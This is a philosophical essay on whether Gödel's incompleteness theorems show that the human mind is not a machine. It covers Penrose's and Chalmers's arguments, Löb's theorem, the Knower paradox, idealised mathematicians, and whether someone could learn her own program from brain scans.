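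Since all the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, and so is whatever the machine knows. The proof isn't circular, because factivity was not one of the axioms. Carlson had to deal with circularity in his harder proof, because his machine's axioms include factivity.

Alexander's machine cannot also know that it is truthful, because the contradiction that refutes the super-strong thesis would then apply to it. In particular, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 will never appear on its list. A truthful machine of this kind can know that it is truthful and that it runs some program, as Carlson's does, or it can know exactly which program it runs, but not both.

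Gödel's imagined brain scientists were in a similar position, but they had learned about their mechanism by experiment, while Alexander's machine has its program among its axioms.

In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander defends describing such a machine as having knowledge rather than beliefs, because the name "believing machine" would suggest that it might assert falsehoods. We know that it doesn't, since we can follow a proof of this that the machine cannot follow.

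### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers came to doubt that people can know their own soundness while examining the second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. In his reply to critics, Penrose presents this argument as the reasoning of a mathematician who has come across a formal system F. She doesn't know whether F covers all her methods of proof, but she supposes that it does ("I am F" for short).

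1. Her methods prove only truths, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. By supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too, and Con(F′) is true.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F′ does not prove Con(F′).
4. But she has just derived Con(F′) from the supposition that she is F. If F covers all her methods, F′ must be able to derive it as well.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

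This argument, unlike the one in section 3.3 of the book, doesn't require her to examine F and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones, but he eventually decided that the flaw was in step 1, where she relies on knowing that her own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the book's critics, he showed that this knowledge leads to a contradiction even without any mention of F.

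Chalmers considers a reasoner who knows Peano arithmetic. "Believes" here means that she is unassailably certain, as she would be of a theorem she had proved. He makes three mild assumptions about her and adds a fourth:

- (1) If she can assert A, she can assert that she believes A.
- (2) She can assert that if she believes A and believes that A implies C, then she believes C.
- (3) She can assert that if she believes A, then she believes that she believes A.
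- (4) She can assert that she does not believe a contradiction.

If belief is a property of the code numbers of sentences, Gödel's method produces a sentence G, and she can prove that G holds if and only if she does not believe G. She can now reason as follows.

1. "Suppose I believe G. I also believe that G implies that I don't believe it. So I believe that I don't believe G."
2. "By (3), I also believe that I do believe G. So I believe a contradiction."
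3. "By (4), I don't believe a contradiction. So I don't believe G."
4. "That is exactly what G states, so G is true."
5. "Since I can assert G, I believe G, by (1)." But in step 3 she asserted that she doesn't.

The reasoning doesn't refer to a program, so it applies to her whether or not she is a machine. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. If Penrose's other premises already contradict one another, the contradiction he reaches is no evidence against "I am F". Chalmers would give up (4). He says people may well be sound, but they can't know it unassailably.

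### Löb's theorem

Chalmers's derivation adapts a theorem of Löb's about any formal system F with enough arithmetic:

If F proves "if F proves A, then A", then F proves A.

For example, a sound system F cannot prove the statement "If F proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even", although the statement is true and seems to express very modest trust in F. By Löb's theorem, F can prove it only if F also proves that 7 is even, which a sound system never does.

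To prove the theorem, suppose that F proves "if F proves A, then A". Gödel's method produces a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "if F proves L, then A".

1. Suppose that F proves L. Then F proves "if F proves L, then A". It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves "F proves L". Therefore F proves A.
2. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves A". Combined with the initial supposition, this gives "if F proves L, then A", which is equivalent to L. So F proves L.
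3. By step 1, F proves A.

When A is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes the second incompleteness theorem: if F proves that it never proves 0 = 1, then F proves 0 = 1.

The proof relies on three facts about what F proves, which correspond to Chalmers's first three assumptions about belief. So if a reasoner who satisfies those assumptions can assert "if I believe A, then A", she can also assert A. Alexander cites Thomason's related 1980 result that a reasoner who believes "if I believe A, then A" for every sentence A will believe every sentence, including the false ones. Löb's reasoning also applies to Alexander's machine, because W_n can take the place of K. The machine knows "if I know φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already knows.

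A system can still prove its own consistency case by case. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) describes a procedure that takes any derivation in Peano arithmetic and produces a proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can define truth for all sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. The procedure picks a level high enough for the derivation and shows that every line is true. Peano arithmetic also proves that this procedure always succeeds.

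Artemov argues that this is a proof of consistency in the sense intended by the mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means. He thinks it undermines Lucas and Penrose, who hold that a consistent machine can't establish its own consistency. But Peano arithmetic has proved only that, for every derivation, there is a proof that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. To conclude that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, one must trust those proofs, and by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that they are trustworthy in general.

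Even an inconsistent system could pass this test, because it proves every sentence, including the sentence that a given derivation is harmless. To rule out a trivial procedure that exploits this, Artemov requires the formal proof to come from an ordinary mathematical argument that is convincing in its own right. The case-by-case proof therefore helps people who already find the reasoning of Peano arithmetic convincing. A machine could use the case-by-case method to dismiss each supposed contradiction as it came up, but would still have no proof that no contradiction will ever appear.

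### The Knower paradox

The contradiction about the sentence D, "D cannot be known", is closely related to a paradox that David Kaplan and Montague published in 1960, now called the Knower paradox. Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, give a short version. Let p be the sentence "she knows that p is false". If p were true, she would know that p is false, and since whatever she knows is true, p would be false. So p can't be true. She can follow this reasoning, so she knows that p is false, which makes p true.

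Alexander and Pedersen prove that the contradiction disappears if whatever she knows is true but she doesn't know this. Then p is false, but she cannot know that, because the argument for it uses a premise she lacks. The result still holds when they add any of a wide range of other axioms about knowledge. They point out that many versions of the paradox assume, without listing it, that she knows all her knowledge is true, because they treat anything provable as known.

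Alexander showed that giving up this knowledge works even if K is a property of code numbers. But it doesn't resolve every paradox about knowledge. In the surprise examination paradox, a teacher announces that an examination will take place next week, on a day the pupils won't know beforehand. They rule out the last day, then the day before it, and so on until no day is left. Alexander found that the usual axioms for this story remain contradictory even without factivity, so he also had to change the definition of a surprise.

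The contradiction in Benacerraf's appendix is a version of the same paradox. Its sentence resembles D, but states that Benacerraf himself cannot prove it. His derivation uses the axiom that whatever he can prove is true, and a rule that whatever he derives from this axiom and arithmetic counts as something he can prove. Alexander's remedy amounts to keeping the axiom and giving up the rule. The axiom is then true, but Benacerraf cannot use it in his proofs, and his argument about machines requires him to.

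*Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the Knower paradox against all arguments of this kind. The paradox requires only that knowledge is true and that people can come to know a sentence by correctly deducing it from things they know. Schwarz thinks the easiest way to block the paradox is to give up the second assumption. But Lucas needs that assumption when he claims to know a Gödel sentence by following a proof, and so does Benacerraf's mathematician. Schwarz himself thinks both assumptions are part of the concept of mathematical knowledge, so he considers the concept inconsistent.

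Schwarz also applies Löb's theorem to belief, and argues that someone who is aware of her own beliefs cannot consistently believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. A commenter pointed out that she might believe the English statement that they are consistent without believing the formal sentence the theorem applies to. Schwarz agreed that there was a gap, though he still suspects a real paradox. The gap resembles the one in Benacerraf's argument between proving that "Fred" is consistent and proving Con(W_j).

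The same reader noticed that the Knower paradox works without the concept of knowledge. We can replace "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue". This also implies A, so the same reasoning yields a true sentence G and the conclusion that "G is true and the sky is blue" is false. It follows that the sky isn't blue. Since this argument doesn't involve knowledge, its mistake must lie in the treatment of truth, and the Knower paradox may rest on the same mistake.

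### Restricting what a reasoner can assert

Penrose thinks it is far too drastic to conclude that mathematicians can't consistently trust their own proofs, since "the whole point of the procedures of mathematical proof is that they instil belief". He suggests restricting what a reasoner can assert instead. His example is an imaginary reasoner that asserts exactly the true P-sentences, which are true statements that a particular computation never stops. It can privately consider anything else, including its own soundness, but can't assert it. No program could be this reasoner, because no program can list exactly the true P-sentences.

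This blocks Chalmers's derivation. The sentence "this reasoner does not believe G" isn't about whether a computation stops, because the reasoner's beliefs aren't the output of any computation. The reasoner therefore never has to assert or deny it. Penrose compares this with set theory, where mathematicians can discuss sets of sets, and sets of those, but run into contradictions if they assume a set of all sets.

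But the restriction also weakens the argument Penrose wanted to defend. In step 4, F′ must derive everything the mathematician can derive from the supposition that she is F. She has derived "if I am F, then F′ is consistent", which is not a P-sentence. If F only has to contain the P-sentences she can prove, it may lack this conditional, and F′ may be unable to derive Con(F′). If F also has to contain such conditionals, her knowledge that she is sound must cover them too, and Penrose would have to show that the paradox doesn't return. Carlson's machine gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that a machine can know, for each P-sentence, that the sentence is true if the machine can know it.

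### Knowledge as an operator, and theories of truth

Logicians call the K of epistemic arithmetic an operator rather than a predicate, which expresses a property. Treating knowledge as an operator avoids the Knower paradox. The drawback is that people do talk about knowing sentences as objects, as when someone says she can prove every sentence on a blackboard.

*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) keeps knowledge as a predicate of all sentences and uses a separate truth predicate to state that whatever someone knows is true. Stern (2018) follows a similar strategy in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*. The Knower paradox then disappears as long as the theory of truth is consistent. Gödel had told Wang that resolving such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, and Stern finds that one theory of truth, KF, does yield such a proof.

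Stern assumes that any program equivalent to the mind would list every law of classical logic. Let λ be a sentence stating that λ is not true. The program lists "λ or not λ", so the mind can prove it, and whatever the mind can prove is true. In KF, if "λ or not λ" is true, then either λ is true or "not λ" is true. Both lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists.

However, this argument doesn't show that the mind surpasses machines. On these assumptions the mind cannot prove "λ or not λ", although a very simple program can list it. A program that omitted some laws of logic might still match the mind. Stern also reports Koellner's finding that mechanism can be neither proved nor refuted under a different theory of truth, so the choice of theory affects what one can prove about mechanism.

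### Which knowledge to give up

People have never known their own programs, if they have any, so a mathematician who accepts that she cannot prove which program she runs gives up nothing she had. Giving up the knowledge that she is sound seems harder. She could still prove that 7 is odd, but she might be unable to prove that if she can prove that 7 is even, then 7 is even. This sounds absurd, because only what is true can be known.

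Alexander answers that accepting this principle is different from being able to prove it. A mathematician might be convinced, for reasons outside mathematics, that everything she can prove is true, and still doubt that she could prove this mathematically. An idealised mathematician is sound because she makes no mistakes, but that doesn't give her a proof that she is sound. She could still prove and assert the same theorems about numbers.

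Programs are in a different position because a designer can easily give a program its own code. The program then cannot prove that it is sound, which is a problem for anyone designing AI systems that rely on their own reasoning.

For people, the choice concerns only what they can know by mathematical proof. Suppose a mathematician could prove, as Carlson's machine can, that whatever she proves is true, and brain scientists then showed her convincing evidence that her program was number 7,301. She could accept both claims. A contradiction would arise only if she could also prove mathematically that her program was number 7,301.

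## A fourth view: there may be no definite program to know

Benacerraf, Lucas, Penrose and Chalmers disagree about what a mathematician could know about her program, but they all treat "the sentences she can prove" as one definite set. If the phrase doesn't pick out a definite set, there is no fact for her to know about which program lists it. Avron's *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses* (2020) lists thirteen versions of the claim that the mind surpasses machines and argues that no two are equivalent. Some are about one person, some about all mathematicians together and some about an idealised mind, and Gödel's theorems affect these differently.

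### One person's theorems

Suppose a mathematician proves 400 theorems in her life. A program that stores the 400 theorems and prints them in order lists exactly what she proved. Infinitely many other programs print the same 400 theorems first, so we can't tell from her record which program she was following, if any.

Any person's output is finite, so a machine can reproduce it from a stored list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Boyer used this argument against Lucas in 1983. A mathematician could even know that the list is hers if someone handed her the program on her last day. She could check that it prints her theorems and never prints both a sentence and its negation. The second incompleteness theorem doesn't prevent this, because the list leaves out nearly everything that follows from her theorems and so isn't a formal system.

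Lucas replied that he was asking what a living person could still do, not what that person has already done. But once we add everything that follows from the person's theorems, as Benacerraf did to get from S to S*, a single mistake can make the result inconsistent. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the episode against Penrose, as evidence that many competent mathematicians were unsound for eleven years. The theorem turned out to be true, but anyone who accepted Kempe's proof had accepted a false step, and that step together with the mathematics that refutes it implies every sentence.

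Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards, and that only what they find unassailably true should count. This replaces the theorems a mathematician has accepted with the ones she would still accept after enough checking.

What a person can prove also changes over time. Avron imagines Lucas learning that the arithmetical truths he could have known at an earlier time are exactly the theorems of some system T. He can now accept that T is consistent, which he couldn't have known before. This involves no contradiction because T no longer describes him, so a person might know exactly which program he used to be.

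A mechanist could reasonably reply that the rules by which someone learns are part of the program too. But the program then determines a set of theorems only once we specify what the person reads and hears. Avron thinks the dispute should have been about whether a mind could be equivalent to a robot that learns and forgets, and sees no Gödelian argument against that equivalence.

### The mathematical community

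Heawood found Kempe's mistake, which suggests looking at mathematicians as a group who correct one another. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argues that any error-free argument that convinces one mathematician will convince another who has fully grasped it. He concludes that different mathematicians' algorithms are all equivalent to "one universally employed formal system".

It isn't clear who belongs to this community. Avron points out that constructivists reject proofs which assume that every statement is either true or false, while most mathematicians use such proofs freely. From the Greeks to Gauss, almost all mathematicians rejected completed infinite collections, which most now accept. Requiring members to agree with today's majority would exclude Euclid and Gauss, but including them would mean that the community has no fixed methods. It is also unclear whether AI models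 that prove theorems belong.

Penrose knew about these disagreements and dismissed them in a footnote, because they concern only very large sets and his argument needs only arithmetic. But he added in brackets that principles about infinite sets can sometimes be used to prove statements of arithmetic. Avron thinks this concession destroys Penrose's case. Suppose a mathematician, W, accepts an axiom I about very large sets, and Penrose doubts it. W can then accept that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when I is added. This is a P-sentence, a statement that a certain search never succeeds. Penrose seems to have no way to establish it, so his own reasoning implies that W's mind surpasses his.

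Penrose could count only what all mathematicians accept, but then a program that matched their shared methods might fall well short of W. He would have shown at most that those shared methods aren't a program, and we could infer little from that about any one mathematician.

Joe Shipman proposed a clearer definition in a 2006 message to a mailing list for logicians. He defined human mathematics as everything that follows logically from the statements that a consensus of human mathematicians will eventually accept as true. Whether a program can list it may then depend on how long humanity survives. If people die out after agreeing on finitely many axioms and rules for generating axioms, a program can list all the consequences, and mechanism would be true of the community regardless of how minds work.

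LaForte, Hayes and Ford, whom Avron cites, argued that a program for the community is also very different from a program for each member. In an endless succession of mathematicians, the nth might know only whether program n ever stops. For each mathematician, a trivial program lists what that person knows, but no program lists everything they know between them, because it would determine for every program whether it stops, which no program can do. This can't happen with finitely many mathematicians who each follow a fixed program, since one program could run all of theirs in turn.

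### What colleagues can prove about one another

A mathematician's colleague can sometimes prove a sentence about her theorems that she can't prove herself. Suppose that Anna can prove exactly what follows from Peano arithmetic, and that program a lists it. Boris also knows Peano arithmetic, and he knows that program a lists exactly what Anna can prove and that whatever she can prove is true. He reasons that if program a ever listed 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true, so program a never lists it. He has proved Con(W_a), which Anna cannot prove.

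Boris needn't be better at mathematics than Anna. He has premises about her that she lacks, and a program that starts from the same premises can list everything he proves. That program has its own consistency sentence, which Boris can't prove but a third colleague might.

Now suppose that they trust each other from the start. Anna's axioms include Boris's program and the principle that whatever he proves is true, and program a lists everything that follows from these enlarged axioms. Boris proves Con(W_a) as before. Anna runs his program until this sentence appears, and concludes that it is true because he proved it. She has now proved the consistency sentence of her own program, whether or not she knows that program a is hers, so by the second incompleteness theorem she is inconsistent.

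In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander worked out what infinitely many machines can know about one another. He places some machines below others, and everything they know is true. He proved that two arrangements are possible:

- Each machine knows exactly which program every machine runs, including its own. It knows that the machines below it are truthful, but not that it is truthful itself.
- Each machine knows that it is truthful and that the machines below it are. It knows the exact programs of the machines below it. It also knows that every machine, including itself, runs some program.

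If Anna is below Boris, the first arrangement lets both know both programs, but only Boris can know that Anna is truthful. In the second arrangement, Boris knows Anna's program and that both are truthful, but he doesn't know which program is his own.

In both arrangements the order must be well-founded, which means that anyone who keeps moving from a machine to one below it must stop after finitely many steps. This rules out circles of trust like the one between Anna and Boris, and endless chains in which machine 0 trusts machine 1, machine 1 trusts machine 2, and so on.

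An endless chain contains no circle, so ruling it out takes a different argument, which uses ordinals. A program can generate an ordering of numbers, and a machine may be able to recognise this ordering as an ordinal. Suppose machine 0 knows machine 1's program and that machine 1 is truthful. Machine 0 can then collect all the programs that machine 1 recognises as generating ordinals, lay those ordinals end to end and add one more element. The result is larger than any ordinal machine 1 can recognise, and machine 0 can recognise it as an ordinal. Machine 1 surpasses machine 2 in the same way, and so on. The limits of what the machines can recognise would then form an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

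The same reasoning shows again why no machine can know both its own program and its own truthfulness. A machine that knew both could recognise an ordinal larger than every ordinal it can recognise.

The argument about endless chains requires machines that can express statements about ordinals and know some basic facts about them. Alexander proved that without this ability, some orders that aren't well-founded also work, though his proof doesn't give an example.

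Real mathematicians trust one another. If they are machines, this mutual trust is possible only because they don't know one another's programs, or because some of it isn't mathematical knowledge.

### The idealised mathematician

Alexander's machines know definite sets of sentences because he specified their axioms. Nobody has specified a human mathematician's axioms. Philosophers idealise her to get from her finite record to an infinite set of sentences. In epistemic arithmetic, she even knows truths of logic too long to write down. Gödel told Wang that by "mind" he meant an individual with an unlimited life span, not the collective mind of the species.

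Avron doubts that the idea of an immortal human mind describes anything. Something essential to being human may guarantee mortality, in which case the idea is contradictory. Even an immortal Archimedes, working alone in a culture without the number zero, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems. Mechanism is also usually a claim about real people, so connecting it with immortal ones would require a further argument.

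Gödel's disjunction depends on the same idealisation. It is a theorem that, for any set of arithmetical sentences, either the set differs from the set of all arithmetical truths or no program lists it. Gödel turns this into a claim about people by taking the set to be "what people can demonstrate". Avron objects that this is legitimate only if those words refer to a definite set, and no mathematical theorem can show that they do. So he rejects Gödel's description of the disjunction as a mathematically established fact.

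The logician Solomon Feferman had also doubted that "the human mind" is a clear enough concept for mathematics. Induction illustrates the problem. A mathematician who accepts induction for the properties that the language of Peano arithmetic can express will also apply it to new properties as she comes to understand them. If she acquires the concept of a true sentence of arithmetic, for example, she can use induction to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So what she can prove by induction depends on concepts she may not have yet. Feferman suggested a partial form of mechanism, in which a mind has finitely many fixed principles but no fixed vocabulary.

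Another doubt concerns what counts as a proof. Avron quotes Koellner as saying that "justification and evidence in mathematics come in degrees". The most cautious mathematicians avoid infinite collections altogether. Others allow collections that can grow without end, and Avron thinks absolute certainty extends no further than this. Most accept ZFC, and some add axioms about even larger sets. Each standard produces a different set of provable sentences.

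These choices matter even for simple statements about whole numbers. If a system T proves a P-sentence, Peano arithmetic plus the single sentence Con(T) also proves it. So for P-sentences, choosing a standard of proof amounts to choosing which consistency sentences to count as proved. Lucas uses these same sentences to distinguish minds from machines.

In 2016, Shapiro considered whether ZFC might contain everything that people can know with full mathematical certainty. This would be a victory for mechanism, but he rejected the idea because he presumed that people also know ZFC's Gödel sentence. Avron replies that Shapiro has moved from what people can prove to what they know. Avron is very confident that ZFC is consistent, because the best mathematicians have used it for over a century without finding a contradiction, but that isn't a proof. If only proofs in ZFC count, a mathematician can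 say exactly which program lists her theorems and lacks only a proof that it is sound, but if other good reasons for belief count too, that program no longer matches what she knows. Because of ambiguities like this, Shapiro finds no plausible version of mechanism precise enough to refute.

The word "can" is just as troublesome. *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten 2005) discusses a proposal on which "Peter can prove this sentence" means "there is a finite proof of it". If a machine can check what counts as a proof, a program can list every sentence that Peter can prove in this sense, so mechanism is true by definition. Gödel rejected this account of the ability to prove things because he held that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing".

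Gödel's own idealisation goes to the opposite extreme. To keep adding consistency sentences through larger and larger ordinals, a mathematician must be able to tell which programs generate ordinals, and Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel’s Disjunctive Argument*, argues that Gödel has to assume she always can. According to Wrigley, people have this ability if and only if they can answer every arithmetical question. No program has it, however much time and memory we allow. The choice of idealisation therefore settles whether the mathematician is a machine, since she must be one under the first idealisation and cannot be one under Gödel's.

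### Competence and performance

The best defence of idealisation comes from linguistics. Linguists follow Noam Chomsky in distinguishing competence, the rules of a language that a speaker has mastered, from performance, what the speaker actually says and understands. Few people can follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" at first hearing. But it follows the same rule as "The mouse the cat bit escaped", and with pencil and paper one can work out that the dog chased the cat. Linguists attribute the difficulty to limited memory. The rules also cover infinitely many sentences, although each speaker utters only finitely many.

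Mathematics offers similar cases. A child who has learned long addition has a method for numbers with a million digits, even though she would make mistakes or give up. As Avron quotes him, the philosopher Timothy Williamson says that talk of "the human mind" works better if all normal people share one intellectual competence and differ only through accidental limits on performance. (Williamson himself considers Gödel's talk of "the human mind" dangerously misleading.)

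This defence is a good answer to the objection that nobody proves infinitely many theorems. But linguistic competence is definite because it consists of a finite set of rules, which a program can follow. If mathematical competence is also a finite set of rules, mechanism is true by assumption, so the defence doesn't help Lucas or Penrose. If it isn't, they need another explanation of what makes it definite.

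Mechanists can accept the comparison, but they still have to separate competence from performance. Forgetting to carry a digit is plainly a failure of performance. Penrose's doubts about W's axiom are much harder to classify. He might accept the axiom after another century of thought, or W might give it up.

Engineers can settle such questions about a pocket calculator from its circuit diagram, which shows what it would do with more memory. Mathematicians have no such diagram of themselves. In a review of the essay collection *Gödel's Disjunction*, Satzer (2017) identifies this as Koellner's main difficulty, that philosophers are idealising the mind without a good model of it. Brain science might provide one, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as the same brain with unlimited memory, and different decisions could lead to different theorems.

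Even a definite competence wouldn't single out one program, because infinitely many programs list the same sentences. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, uses Rice's theorem to show that no mechanical method can sort the programs that list exactly what the idealised mind can know from those that don't. Linguists have a similar problem, since different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. To find out which grammar a speaker uses, they need other evidence, such as how children learn or which mistakes people make.

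### Koellner's disjunction

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines a theory in which sentences about truth and provability can themselves be true or provable. The theory can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction, even when he strengthens the axioms about what the idealised mind can prove. He concludes, in a passage Cheng quotes, that either "the mind cannot be mechanized" and "there are absolutely undecidable statements" have no definite meaning, or they are about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as anyone might find.

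The lack of a model of the mind and the different standards of proof make the first possibility more likely. Benacerraf's conclusion would still be meaningful in that case. "Bald" has no exact cutoff, but a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line. Similarly, there may be many ways to make "what she can prove" precise, but Reinhardt's refutation of the super-strong thesis applies to every one that satisfies the axioms of epistemic arithmetic, so she can't know which program is hers on any of these.

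Other ways of making "what she can prove" precise don't satisfy the axioms, and under those she may know her program. If the phrase means the 400 theorems she actually proved, the program is a list of them. If it means whatever has a proof in ZFC, she can write the program on a few sheets of paper.

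## Learning one's program from the outside

A mathematician who is a machine cannot prove which program is hers if "what she can prove" satisfies the axioms of epistemic arithmetic. But somebody else might tell her. Suppose a neuroscientist who has studied her brain for ten years hands her a printout and says it is her program, number 7,301, which lists exactly the sentences she can prove. The number is a transparent name in Benacerraf's sense, so she can write down the program's consistency sentence, Con(W_7301).

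She might have one or more of these reasons to believe him:

- a proof, using only principles she can see to be true, that program 7,301 lists exactly what she can prove
- inductive evidence, such as scans that match the program and a long run of correct predictions about her theorems
- testimony, if she can't judge the scans herself but knows that he is honest and usually right

The incompleteness theorems rule out only a mathematical proof of which program a mind is running. They concern what follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. A brain scan or a colleague's word is not an axiom of the mind's mathematics, so the theorems don't prevent a mind from learning about its program that way. For this reason, Shapiro left room for good inductive evidence, and Gödel, as Penrose reports, thought people might discover such a program empirically.

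### What the evidence adds

A neuroscientist could predict a subject's answers to a thousand problems and check each prediction after she has worked on the problem. A perfect score would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove which program she is running, because two programs can produce the same output for a billion lines and then diverge. Brain scans help because they show how she reaches her answers. An engineer who knows a calculator's circuits can predict its answers to sums nobody has tried, and a sufficiently good brain science might make similar predictions possible for her.

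As Chalmers pointed out, such evidence comes from outside the program, so she can use it without contradiction to learn that the program is consistent. Similarly, a computer that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic never lists Con(PA), but it will if an engineer adds that sentence as an axiom. This wouldn't show that the computer had been running a different program before.

The neuroscientist might offer her something stronger than evidence, a proof of Con(W_7301). She could check every step. But if program 7,301 is hers, the proof must use at least one axiom that she cannot come to know mathematically, since otherwise she could prove Con(W_7301) herself. She would have to take that axiom on his word, so for her the proof would amount to testimony.

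A real mathematician would also have trouble reading the printout. In 1995 Putnam objected to Penrose that a program for the human mind might be too long for anyone to survey. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons. If the printout had one line for each connection, reading it at one line per second would take more than three million years. Gödel's theorem is the obstacle only for an idealised mathematician, who has time to read the whole printout.

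*Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) draws on a suggestion Kreisel made in 1972. Kreisel pointed out that the second incompleteness theorem leaves open whether people could have non-mathematical evidence that a formal system is sound. He dismissed one kind of evidence, the general experience that such systems have worked well so far, as a sham, because nobody has statistical principles for judging it and it would have to support the whole system, not just the part people have used. He thought people actually trust a system like *Principia Mathematica* because they reflect on what its terms mean.

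This method won't help with the printout. The printout's instructions describe the firing of neurons, and she can't tell by reflecting on them whether the program will ever list 0 = 1. Her best reason for thinking it won't is that the program is hers and she trusts her own proofs.

### Beliefs that a program can withdraw

A program can also reach beliefs about consistency by trial and error. Suppose it accepts the consistency sentence of every formal system, keeps searching each system for a contradiction, and withdraws the sentence if it finds one. The program makes many mistakes at first, but it eventually withdraws every false sentence and never withdraws a true one.

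The mathematician could follow this rule even if she is a machine. She would accept Con(W_7301) today and, if it is true, keep it for ever. The second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to lists from which nothing is ever removed. But she can never tell whether a belief is final, because tomorrow's search might find a contradiction.

The philosopher Timothy McCarthy studies reasoners of this kind in a chapter of Hellman and Cook (2018), *Hilary Putnam on Logic and Mathematics*. He notes that Gödel wanted mathematicians to use inductive methods, as physicists do, and that Putnam was the first to work out the logic of trial and error.

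The claim that she can prove everything program 7,301 lists is harder to test than a consistency sentence. A single contradiction refutes Con(W_7301), but no single observation refutes this claim, because she might still prove a sentence she has so far failed to prove. The claim has the form "for every x there is a y", where x is a sentence on the list and y is her proof of it. McCarthy proves that no consistent program that revises its beliefs by a mechanical rule eventually accepts every true sentence of this form, provided that any two courses its beliefs might take can still lead to a common position. This doesn't rule out that she might settle on the right answer about program 7,301.

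Putnam read McCarthy's chapter in December 2015, a few months before he died, and asked how far the result vindicated Penrose. McCarthy answered "not much". A mechanist can accept that any given program will be unable to make some reasonable inductions, or that two reasonable courses of inquiry may permanently diverge.

### Believing the neuroscientist and trusting oneself

Suppose the mathematician accepts the neuroscientist's evidence and believes that whatever she can prove is true. She infers that everything on program 7,301's list is true, and therefore that Con(W_7301) is true. But if program 7,301 is consistent, it does not list that sentence. She now believes a mathematical truth missing from what was supposed to be a complete list of her mathematics, so she may wonder whether she has refuted the neuroscientist.

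Penrose's second argument implies that a mind who is told she is program F is not F. If she is F, then F together with the axiom "I am F" is sound, and so consistent. That system cannot prove its own consistency, but she has just seen that its consistency follows from her being F, so she is not F.

Chalmers restated the argument with the stronger supposition "I know that I am F". He noted that even this version, if it worked, would prevent people from discovering empirically that they were some system F. Penrose replied that he needs only "I am F", and that the argument therefore rules out every knowable system, "whether we might empirically come to believe in it or not". If Penrose is right, the mathematician can tell that the printout is wrong without looking at any scans.

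The simplest of several ways to resist this conclusion follows Lewis's reply to Lucas. Program 7,301 describes only what she could prove before the neuroscientist arrived, so it is no surprise that Con(W_7301) is missing from its list. The difficulty returns only if she learns which program describes her new situation and also claims to know that everything she now infers with his help is true.

She could instead say, as Gaifman would, that her belief in Con(W_7301) is not mathematical knowledge, because it depends on brain scans. Program 7,301 may then list exactly what she can prove, even though she has excellent reasons to believe Con(W_7301), which it omits.

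This is more than relabelling, because the incompleteness theorems limit what she can prove, not how confident she can be. Suppose she is 95% sure that the program is hers and 99% sure that she proves only truths. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is then at most 6%, so she should be at least 94% sure of Con(W_7301).

She could also learn from the program that her own methods are unsound. If the neuroscientist runs it for a month and it lists 0 = 1, she has to give up either her belief that the program is hers or her belief that her methods are sound. She might decide that he misread the scans. But if his evidence is strong enough, she should conclude that her methods would eventually lead her into a contradiction. Even a careful logician can discover this kind of mistake, as Gottlob Frege did in 1902. He had thought his axioms for sets were laws of logic until Bertrand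 Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose's argument rules out such a discovery because it treats her soundness as certain, so any conflict must mean that the printout is wrong. Chalmers rejects that certainty on other grounds, because it leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about a program.

### Recognising the printout as one's own

Now suppose the neuroscientist labels his printouts with subject numbers instead of names. The mathematician reads that program 7,301 belongs to Subject 12. She could learn everything about Subject 12's brain and theorems and still not know that the program is hers, because she doesn't know that she is Subject 12.

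The philosopher John Perry described a similar case in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess". Perry called "I" an essential indexical because no description can replace it. Whatever description he used, he could have believed that the person it described was making a mess without realising that he was that person.

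The mathematician needs the same kind of realisation before she can infer Con(W_7301). She trusts her own proofs but may have no opinion about Subject 12's. When she learns that she is Subject 12, she gains a reason to believe Con(W_7301), which is a sentence about whole numbers. A fact about who she is can bear on arithmetic because people often judge an answer by its source, as when someone accepts a sum after learning that it came from a reliable calculator.

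As Benacerraf's case of the stranger's computer shows, she would face this limit on what she can prove even if she never suspected that the program was hers. C.H. Whiteley made a related point in a 1962 reply to Lucas, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the main objections to Lucas's argument. Whiteley's example was, in effect, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can consistently assert it, but Lucas couldn't even if he lost his memory and forgot that he was Lucas. Nobody would infer that other people have better minds than Lucas, since each of them has a sentence of the same kind.

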